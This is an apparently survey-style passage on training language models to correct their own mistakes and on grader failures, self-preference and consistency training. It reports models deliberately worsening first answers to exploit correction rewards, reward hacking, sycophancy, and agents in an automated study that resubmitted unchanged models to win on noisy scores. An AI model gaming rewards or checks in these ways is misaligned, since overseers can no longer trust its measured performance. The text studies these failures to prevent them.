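Both stages contributed to the result. On MATH, the gain from first to second answer fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the bonus. A model trained on single answers reached 61.8% at the first attempt but fell to 59.4% after reviewing its work. SCoRe's corrections also helped more than extra sampling alone. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions to correct the other half raised it by 10.5.

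### Training an editor on its own drafts

Imitation can work better when the mistakes in the input are ones the model currently makes. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (Yao, 2026) studies LLaDA2.1-mini, a diffusion language model that fills in many blank positions at once. The model chooses the tokens in each step independently of one another, so they may not fit together. LLaDA2.1 therefore has an editing step that replaces a token already in the text when the model gives a different one a high enough probability.

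The model's developers trained this editor on text with some tokens swapped for random ones, so "capital" might become "banana". The errors in the model's own drafts are much more plausible, such as a wrong digit in a calculation.

Yao's method makes two passes over each training text. In the first, the current model fills in blanked-out positions without updating its parameters. Some of its guesses then go into the text as if they were finished tokens, though random tokens still fill 5% of these positions. In the second pass, the model learns to replace the wrong guesses with the original tokens and to leave the right guesses alone. Every update raises the probability of an original token, so the model's mistakes are used only as input.

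Yao trained a small set of added parameters on 50,000 English educational web pages and left the procedure for generating text unchanged. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, PIQA physical common sense, and CMATH Chinese primary-school mathematics.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits per 100 tokens, before | Edits per 100 tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 43.71% | 44.59% | 4.51 | 2.57 |
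| PIQA | 82.37% | 84.00% | 2.69 | 1.78 |
| CMATH | 82.33% | 87.80% | 4.26 | 1.73 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.00% | 30.00% | 2.33 | 1.46 |

Most of the gain on CMATH came from copying the final number correctly. In one problem, the original model worked out 1,440 km but gave 4,440 as its answer. On a TriviaQA question about dog breeds, it wrote 7,819 tokens of repeated revisions without giving a usable answer, while the retrained model answered "labrador" and stopped after 49 tokens. The method didn't help with the hard reasoning in AIME.

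Yao compared the retrained model only with the released one, not with one trained on the same web pages with random errors, so the comparison can't show how much the source of the errors mattered. The retrained model's answers on CMATH were also about 55% longer and took two and a half times as many passes through the network, which may have contributed to the gain. *BackPlay* (2026) reports that, of two other diffusion models with trained correctors, RemeDi uses random tokens as its training errors and PRISM uses the model's own predictions.

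### Reasoning models and agents

Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely produces examples of self-correction for a model to learn from. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that at most 0.3% of samples turned a wrong answer into a right one, even when the researchers inserted words such as "Wait".

Developers have therefore built training data that gives the model mistakes to correct. *S²R* (2025) first trains the model to imitate sequences that contain several of its own wrong solutions, each followed by a check that detects the error, and that end with a correct solution. It then strengthens this behaviour with reinforcement learning. *ScRPO* (2025) collects wrong answers to problems that the model solves between a third and two thirds of the time, and periodically has the model correct them.

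Agents, which act through tools over many steps, often receive outside evidence that something has gone wrong. *ReTerm* (2026) trains agents that work on the command line. It saves the states in which the base model failed, has a stronger model continue from them, and trains on about 10,000 successful recoveries. The loss covers only the stronger model's tokens, so the failed steps serve as context and the agent doesn't learn to imitate them.

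In *FC-SWE* (2026), a coding agent whose patch fails its tests gets a second attempt. The training system restores the original code and gives the agent the failed patch and the test results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, this training beat GRPO without recovery attempts by 2.9 points after one attempt and 4.3 after two. It also did better than two independent attempts. Two thirds of the two-attempt gain was present after the first attempt, so much of the benefit came from better first patches.

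*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of correction without outside evidence. In its method, Self-Disagreement, the model answers a question and then argues against its answer, whether or not it was right. The model then rules on whether the opposing answer is correct and gives a final answer. A program scores the first and final answers and the ruling, but training never scores the argument, so the model has no direct incentive to argue weakly.

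They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B this way and also retrained both models with SCoRe. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks before and after each model argued against its own answer.

| Training | Qwen, first answer | Qwen, final answer | Gemma, first answer | Gemma, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 50.0% | 27.0% | 19.9% |
| Rewards for the first answer only | 54.1% | 50.1% | 37.0% | 23.1% |
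| SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 55.9% | 36.9% | 37.8% |

Self-Disagreement gave the best final answers, but they were only 0.3 and 0.9 points more accurate than the same models' first answers. As with SCoRe on MATH, most of the improvement came from no longer changing right answers to wrong ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SCoRe, which trains on a plain instruction to look for errors and never on opposing arguments.

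### Making mistakes in order to repair them

Rewarding a model for correcting its answers could teach it to get the first answer wrong on purpose. Whether training reinforces this depends on how much of the second answer's reward is credited to the first. In SCoRe, none of it is, because the update for each answer uses only that answer's own reward.

Suppose instead that the first answer also received a fraction γ of the second's reward, and let α be the multiplier in the bonus. The first answer would earn 1 + γ if both answers were right, and γ(1 + α) if it was wrong and the second repaired it. A model that could always repair its mistakes would therefore gain from making them whenever γα is greater than 1. With SCoRe's α of 10, any γ above 0.1 would be enough. Kumar and colleagues tried a γ of 0.8 with α at 1, which is below this threshold, and the model went back to copying its first answer.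 *FC-SWE* also scores each attempt by its own test result, so a later success doesn't raise the score of an earlier failure.

Self-Disagreement gives the exchange a single score, so the first answer shares in the reward for the final one. Abbasloo and Cheng report that they have seen models deliberately worsen their first answers to exploit such a reward. Their scoring gives 1 point for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. The final answer counts double if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong. A model that is correct throughout scores 2.4 points. A model that starts with a mistake, argues for another wrong answer and then finds the correct one also scores 2.4, so a deliberate mistake can't score more than being correct throughout.

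The main test for this behaviour compares the model's first-answer accuracy with that of the original model and of models trained without a reward for repairs. Self-Disagreement passes, since its first answers were about as accurate as those of the models rewarded for the first answer only. SCoRe's first answers on HumanEval were slightly worse than the original model's (52.4% compared with 53.7%), but the difference is only two programs. Deliberate mistakes on a few easy problems might barely change the average, so a stricter test would check the problems that the original model nearly always solved.

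### Better first answers or better corrections

A final score can also rise because the first answers improve, even in training aimed at correction. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart and then revise it. The paper reports that first attempts improved during training and that rewarding only the final attempt worked best.

Reasoning models often keep working after they have reached an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this later reasoning corrects a mistake. They used another model to find every point in the reasoning where a possible final answer appeared, and a program to check each answer. Human reviewers looked at 426 of these points and judged that 94% were correctly identified. Across eight models and five sets of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the later reasoning left the answer unchanged.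 It usually turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 2% of the time.

Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's first answers by 7.7 points, and reasoning after the first answer added only 0.1. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Training on more examples of successful correction also made little difference. The chance that a Llama model followed a wrong answer with a right one was 5.0% when none of the training examples contained a correction and 5.3% when all of them did. These figures leave out errors that a model fixes before it first states an answer, so they probably understate how much reasoning models correct themselves.

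The share of mistakes that a model corrects is a poor measure of self-correction by itself. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods with high correction rates had lower final accuracy, perhaps because the models made unnecessary changes. Evaluations also need to report the share of correct answers that the model makes wrong.

Another approach is to give every model the same first answers, so that only the corrections can differ, but then the mistakes are no longer the model's own. In Kumar and colleagues' programming experiment, a model trained on paired answers repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%. When it revised its own programs, however, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

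Abbasloo and Cheng instead separate the two effects by calculation. They challenged each model's answers to 327 questions with arguments from 16 other models and one from the model itself, and sorted the cases by which side was right. If π is the share of cases of one kind and r is how often the model ends on the right answer in them, total accuracy is the sum of π × r. The change after training then has two parts:

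Σ (π_new − π_old) × r_old + Σ π_new × (r_new − r_old)

The first sum is the gain from starting with better answers, and the second is the gain from handling the same situations better. For Qwen, Self-Disagreement gained 1.3 points from better starting answers and 11.1 from better handling. SCoRe gained 0.9 from better starting answers and lost 1.3 through worse handling. The table shows how often Qwen ended on the right answer in each situation.

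| Situation | Before training | After Self-Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, challenger wrong | 53.3% | 88.9% |
| Model wrong, challenger right | 84.1% | 53.3% |
| Both right | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Both wrong | 3.5% | 4.3% |

The trained model kept far more of its right answers but also rejected more valid challenges. It did better overall, partly because the model was right and the challenger wrong more than twice as often as the reverse. Against the strongest challenger, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemma's accuracy fell from 76.3% before training to 72.3% after. But the training did more than make the models reject challenges more often. When Qwen faced the same first answers and challenges before and after training, the average of its success rates in the first two situations rose from 68.7% to 73.8%.

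When both sides were wrong, the model had to find the right answer itself. Of the four situations, this is the closest to correcting a mistake without help, and training barely improved the model's success in it.

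## Mistakes that are never sampled or never recognised

The methods described so far can penalise or repair a mistake only if it occurs in the training samples and a grader recognises it. A kind of mistake that fails either condition is a blind spot, and training may leave it alone or make it more common. A grader can also reject a good answer, and training then moves the model away from something it should keep.

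### Rare faults

Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose of some drug in 1 of every 10,000 answers. A developer who samples 8,000 answers has only a 55% chance of seeing the fault at all:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^8000 ≈ 0.55

If the grader recognises half of such faults, the chance that the run contains at least one recognised case falls to about 33%. Ten million answers in use would contain about 1,000 dangerous doses. The developer would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of sampling the fault at least once, or about 60,000 for the same chance of sampling a case the grader recognises.

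Sampling a mistake once doesn't remove it, since one negative example among thousands of answers may change the model very little. On-policy training also penalises a mistake less often as it becomes rarer, so the last occurrences take the longest to remove.

The calculation assumes that the training prompts resemble users' questions. The fault might occur in 1 of every 10 answers about one drug and nowhere else, and 1 in 1,000 users' questions might be about that drug. If the training prompts never mention the drug, no number of samples will reveal the fault.

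### Errors that the grader accepts

In another simplified case, a model has three possible answers to a question. One is right, one is an error the grader always recognises, and one is an error it never recognises. Training removes the recognised error completely, and the other two answers split its probability in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

| | Before training | After training |
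|---|---|---|
| Recognised error | 40% | 0% |
| Unrecognised error | 30% | 50% |
| Right answer | 30% | 50% |
| Error rate that the grader measures | 40% | 0% |
| True error rate | 70% | 50% |

The model is now right half the time, which is an improvement. But the unrecognised error has become much more common, even though the measured error rate has fallen to zero.

In real training, a penalty on the recognised error might also discourage the unrecognised one, if the two are similar enough. But the softmax update gives the likelier of the remaining answers more than a proportional share of the probability taken from the recognised error. If the unrecognised error had started at 35% and the right answer at 25%, proportional sharing would take them to 58% and 42%, and actual penalties would widen the gap further. Rewarding the accepted answers wouldn't help either, because the grader gives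 both the same reward. In GRPO, a group in which every answer passes doesn't change the model.

Many automatic checks are one-sided in this way. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checks for specific faults, such as a broken format or an inconsistent intermediate claim. An answer that fails such a check is very probably wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong in ways the check doesn't cover.

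Tests for computer programs have the same weakness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A wrong program that passes weak tests passes them every time, so drawing more samples doesn't average the error out.

How much harm this does depends on whether the model comes to produce the accepted errors more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors and reports cases of both kinds. On one set of programming problems, weak tests inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on held-out problems, and the wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common over 800 steps. In another experiment, researchers rigged a grader to reward the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared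 with 85.6% in clean training. In a third experiment, the grader was a language model that tended to accept any text that opened like reasoning. Eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

### Models that grade their own answers

The cheapest grader is often the model itself, but it has to be able to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Mistral-7B scored answers to about 60,000 prompts and gave more than 80% of the answers a 4 out of 5. At that rate, two answers to the same prompt would tie at least 64% of the time if the model scored them independently, and a tie gives iterative DPO no rejected answer. Mistral-7B is a small and now very old model, and the self-grading method originally used one ten times as large.

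A stronger model can tell answers apart and still rate its own too highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) uses the term self-preference for a model favouring its own outputs over those of other models or people. Self-preference is harmless when the model's own answers are better. To distinguish harmless from harmful self-preference, Chen, Wei and colleagues used questions with known answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025). Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

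On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in 55% of comparisons. When exactly one of the two answers was right and it chose its own, it was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to prefer the ones they gave. The model is therefore least reliable as a grader on the answers a developer most wants to penalise. A model that took a faulty step while solving a problem may well accept the same step when checking it, even without favouring its own work. Having the models write out long reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem.

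Repeated self-grading can make the overestimate grow. In *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), models translated sentences, scored their own translations, revised them, and kept a revision only if they scored it higher. A human rater scored 50 translations from Yoruba on a scale from −25 to 0. The table shows how much higher each model scored its own work than the rater did.

| Model | At the start | After ten rounds |
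|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement. One sentence was about mice that were no longer diabetic, but GPT-4 wrote that healthy rats had developed diabetes. After two revisions, GPT-4 had raised its score for its own output from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11. The rule for keeping revisions probably contributes to this, because it selects those whose faults the model overlooks. The experiment involved no training, but iterative DPO with a self-grading model would build the same choices into the parameters. Accurate external feedback reduced the bias.

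### Errors that a model corrects only in a user's text

Sometimes a model knows enough to correct an error and still doesn't do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained a wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the statement appeared at the start of the model's own answer, and the model continued from there. Tsui then calculated

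1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's answer) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

For example, if a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but only 28% of the time after the same error in its own text, the relative drop is 65%. The average drop across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain this drop, because the models corrected the same errors when they came from the user.

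Tsui calls the measure the Self-Correction Blind Spot, a narrower use of "blind spot" than the one here. The inserted errors weren't the models' own mistakes, but Tsui also collected mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected. When these appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For the mistakes they missed, it is unclear whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. A model grading its own answers also reads them as input, so the change of role should help a little, but the low figures suggest that it would still miss most of its natural mistakes.

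The likely cause of the gap is the training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that could signal a correction. Adding "Wait" after the inserted error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average, without any training. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no gap, and some did slightly better with errors in their own text.

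These large effects seem to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that examples of correction barely changed how often a Llama model repaired its answers. A possible explanation is that Tsui's inserted errors were mostly ones the models could already correct, whereas many natural mistakes come from missing knowledge. Checking would then help much more with the inserted errors.

### Mistakes that models share

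Using a different model as the grader avoids direct self-preference, but the two models may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both answered wrongly.

| Collection of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong choices |
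|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Some agreement on wrong answers is natural, because many questions have one tempting wrong option. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because it counted shared mistakes as correct.

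Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when models graded free-text answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones also tended to make more similar mistakes.

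How much does it help to pick a grader from another family of models? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from a simple formula. If two graders accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two graders each accept 25% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 6.3% of false claims. That share would rise to 11.1% if their errors had a correlation of 0.26, and to 13.0% if the correlation were 0.36.

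Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was 8.4% for pairs within a family and 8.9% for pairs across families. Differences in accuracy between graders can easily matter more than a drop in correlation of this size.

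Some shared errors are detectable without an answer key. A grader that accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is more must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues found that such double acceptances exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, when they used the models' written verdicts and adjusted for a tendency to say yes. But this check can't detect the error of a grader that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those verdicts are consistent.

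### Training for consistency

Some training methods grade a model's answers by their consistency. In the simplest, the model answers a problem many times and its most common answer is treated as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that this can work well at first. In one study, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most of the model's wrong answers also differed from the wrong majority answer and so received no reward. This depends on the wrong answers being varied. Once the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, training rewards that answer and penalises the right one. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

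*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested how consistency training affects existing faults. Open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were first fine-tuned to have one of four faults. Some agreed with users' wrong arithmetic (sycophancy), some exploited loopholes in how a task was scored (reward hacking), and some relied on misleading cues in restaurant reviews. Others became broadly harmful after narrow training on, for example, risky financial advice (emergent misalignment).

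They then applied seven consistency methods. Five had the model produce new answers, in most cases selecting, scoring or revising them, and trained it to imitate the results. The other two trained the model to respond the same way to a prompt with and without a misleading cue. None explicitly penalised bad answers, so the experiment is about what passes a consistency test and doesn't measure the effect of negative updates.

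| Fault | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading cues | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that the difference comes from how stable each fault is. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while attempts at reward hacking varied widely. A fault that appears in nearly every sample can pass a consistency test as easily as a good habit can.

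A control experiment supports part of this explanation. When the models imitated their own most likely answers, with no scoring or selection, reward hacking fell by 7.1 percentage points and sycophancy by 0.7. When they instead imitated their own revised answers, sycophancy rose by 7.8 points. The selection or revision step therefore seems to entrench sycophancy, whereas much of the reduction in reward hacking comes from training on self-generated text of any kind.

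Replacing the consistency test with an outside reward model gave the same pattern, so a new grader isn't enough if it also accepts the fault. The change in sycophancy also depended on the starting model, with an average rise of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama but almost no change in versions already trained on human preferences. Africa and Mani induced all of these faults on purpose, and results varied greatly between runs, so the percentages may not carry over to faults that arise naturally.

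### Good answers marked as bad

Rule-based checkers for mathematics more often make the opposite error, marking right answers as wrong. *TinyV* (2025) examined answers that one such checker had marked as wrong and found that 38.5% of them were right. This happened mainly because the checker couldn't match ordinary language in the model's answer or the answer key. A checker that compares text may also treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers.

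*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) measures a checker's errors without a human judge. The method rewrites a known right answer without changing its value, so any rejection must be a mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that, of four checker configurations audited on such rewrites, the strictest accepted 53.8% and the most lenient 95.2%. Changing the value instead reveals wrong acceptances. One checker accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, because it allowed an error proportional to the size of the number.

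The direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, as these figures from Gupta and Joshi's review show.

| Grader | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | Remaining signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Weak model with a list of criteria, medicine | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 |
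| Weak model with a list of criteria, science | 4.4% | 19.8% | 0.76 |

The last column is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which equals the average reward for a good answer minus the average reward for a bad one. It would be 1 with a perfect grader. If the errors are random, a low positive value mostly slows learning, while a negative value would teach the model to prefer bad answers. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% using correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30%.

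If a checker wrongly rejects a fixed share of correct answers, those answers make up a larger share of the negative examples as the model improves. Suppose a checker rejects 10.4% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. If the model is correct half the time, about 9% of the rejected answers are correct. If the model is correct 90% of the time, about 48% are. GRPO makes this worse because it penalises a rejected answer most heavily when it is the only one in its group.

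The correct answers that a grader wrongly rejects may also be the most valuable ones. Gupta and Joshi report that one grader, working without an answer key, rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Training on that grader's verdicts would discourage many of the model's rare correct answers to hard problems.

When nobody knows the right answer, a low score is weak evidence of a mistake. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* that a low-scoring sample may be a correct alternative to the reference answer. They get one good answer per prompt from a stronger model, treat all the small model's answers as unlabelled, and train towards a graded set of weights instead of marking low scorers as wrong. The small model still assigns the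 scores, so its grading errors still affect training, but less.

A second checker can recover some wrongly rejected answers. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, a small language model re-examined only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. The study didn't report how many wrong answers the second checker let through.

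### Outside graders, varied graders and deliberate search

The evidence suggests that these failures come partly from weak set-ups. Better graders and a deliberate search for faults can prevent some of them, but neither prevents them all.

Outside graders help most when the model would otherwise grade itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards the majority answer only if a program can check a formal proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with the known answers. In another study, providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse that majority voting can cause, but only when the researchers chose those problems selectively rather than at random. Outside graders still have limits. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the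 original question. Many alignment failures have no such checker, and some have no agreed benchmark.

Using varied graders catches errors that only one of them makes, but not the errors they share. According to one estimate in Gupta and Joshi's review, nine leading models used as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes. If nine judges each caught half of a certain kind of fault, independently, and any one of them could reject an answer, only 1 fault in 512 would pass, compared with 1 in 4 for two such judges. Giving every judge a veto also increases wrong rejections. Nine independent judges that each reject 5% of good answers would together reject 37% of them.

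Deliberate search makes rare faults more common in the samples. In the dangerous-dose example, thirty answers to questions about the right drug would give a 96% chance of seeing the fault, whereas random sampling would need tens of thousands. Search can also find faults in graders. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers looked for short texts that fooled a judge and trained the judge to reject them. The average number of wrongly accepted answers per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses happened again. A fresh search still found new texts that fooled the improved judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

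If a search of 30,000 answers finds no recognised faults, the developer can be about 95% confident that such faults occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers to prompts of that kind. This estimate doesn't cover other kinds of prompt, or faults the grader doesn't recognise. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know a drug's safe dose could read all 30,000 answers and still approve one that recommends a dangerous dose.

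## Training against deception, sycophancy and other alignment failures

Programs cannot check honesty as reliably as arithmetic, but researchers have built public benchmarks for many alignment failures, and developers can use them to compare training methods for removing those failures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes 1,601 training methods that AI agents devised against ten such failures. About three quarters of the methods used the trained model's own outputs, but often as answers to imitate rather than mistakes to penalise.

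### How the agents searched

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on one open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a program to implement it. After another model approved the code, the program trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. The rules banned the use of benchmark questions and stronger models' answers, so the training answers had to come from the small model itself, public datasets or templates.

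A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks for the failure. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training had closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 0.40 to 0.70 closes half the gap to 1.00. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is low if even one benchmark barely improves. For example, shares of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. The table gives the best result for each failure.

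| Failure | Behaviour that the benchmarks penalise | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model otherwise treats as false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request that has been disguised | 67% |
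| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it doesn't belong | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without the knowledge to do so | 39% |
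| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy scores, usually more than 150. Some agents tried to exploit the noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of these became a reported result. Anthropic's 85% figure for deception, however, is an average over several runs, so it doesn't depend on a single lucky search.

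### Whose answers the methods penalised

Chen and colleagues sorted the methods by their main form of training.

| Main form of training | Methods | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 901 | 56% |
| Preference optimisation, such as DPO | 448 | 28% |
| Self-distillation | 220 | 14% |
| Merging models | 30 | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 0.1% |

In self-distillation, the model learns to match the probabilities of a copy of itself working under better conditions. Self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning together accounted for 70% of the methods, though some of these also contained a penalty. An unlikelihood term appeared in 19% of all methods. Unlikelihood terms and preference optimisation would together cover 47% if no method used both.

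In the breakdown, 74% of the methods drew on the model's own outputs, but those outputs could be preferred answers, rejected answers, or examples for imitation, so the breakdown doesn't show how many methods used the model's own failures as rejected answers. Of the methods against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, so nearly all of them had rejected answers of some kind. For jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation partway through, when the latter began to score better.

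One of the study's example methods, which uses DPO against sycophancy, does reject the model's own text. The model answers a question, and a template challenges the answer with a line such as "Are you sure?" The model then writes two replies, one under an instruction to hold its position and the other under an instruction to concede, and is trained to prefer the first. Because the model wrote the rejected reply on request, like the errors that Rao and colleagues had a model insert, it may differ from how the model gives in without being told to. This example was also unusual, since 98% of the methods against sycophancy used the model's own non-sycophantic answers as targets.

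The study's best method against deception, which it prints in full, uses no negative examples. The small model first answers plain questions, such as one about the capital of Australia. Training then raises the probability of the same answer when the prompt adds pressure, for example by offering a $200 tip for a pleasing reply. Other examples begin with a false statement and ask the model to continue truthfully. The target is a short correction followed by the model's own answer.

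The best human proposal for deception was similar. It came from one of 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it. The method samples the model under pressure and keeps the prompts on which the model contradicts its earlier statements. It then discards the false answers and trains the model to imitate its honest ones. The model's failures therefore determine which prompts are used for training, but training never directly lowers the probability of those failures. The researcher left out rejected answers on purpose, citing the experiment in which DPO on a model's own refusals made it refuse less.

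### What self-distillation added

To see whether the training data or the loss mattered more, Chen and colleagues repeated the search against sycophancy under three sets of restrictions.

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data, including the model's own answers | 4.5% |
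| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Using the model's own answers didn't help until the agents could also use self-distillation. In its usual form, this loss changes the logit of each token v by

η × (q(v) − p(v))

where q is the probability from the copy, p is the probability from the model being trained, and η is the step size. Suppose the model gives a conceding word a probability of 0.50 under pressure, while the copy, which sees the question without the pressure, gives it 0.20. With a step size of 1, the word's logit falls by 0.30. The other tokens gain or lose according to the copy's probabilities. Self-distillation can thus make a failure less likely and also specify what should replace it, which a plain negative update can't do.

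Chen and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they conclude that supervised fine-tuning cannot express what self-distillation expresses. Imitating a very large number of answers sampled from the same copy of the model would, on average, move the logits in the same direction. But self-distillation uses the full probabilities and so avoids the randomness of sampling, which could matter a lot in a 30-minute run. Chen and colleagues also ran only one search for each set of restrictions, and the scores come from the benchmarks that the agents were optimising.

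The best unrestricted method also improved the copy. It used activation steering to shift the copy's internal activity away from a direction associated with sycophancy, then trained the model to match the steered copy without being steered itself.

### Tests outside the training benchmarks

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats the whole alignment problem as one of generalising from the measures a developer has to the behaviour the developer wants. It proposes a useful standard for judging training against alignment failures, which is to test the model on measures that training didn't use as well as on new examples of the ones it did.

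Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The researchers then chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and applied it to a larger model, up to 4.7 times the original size, and the improvements carried over.

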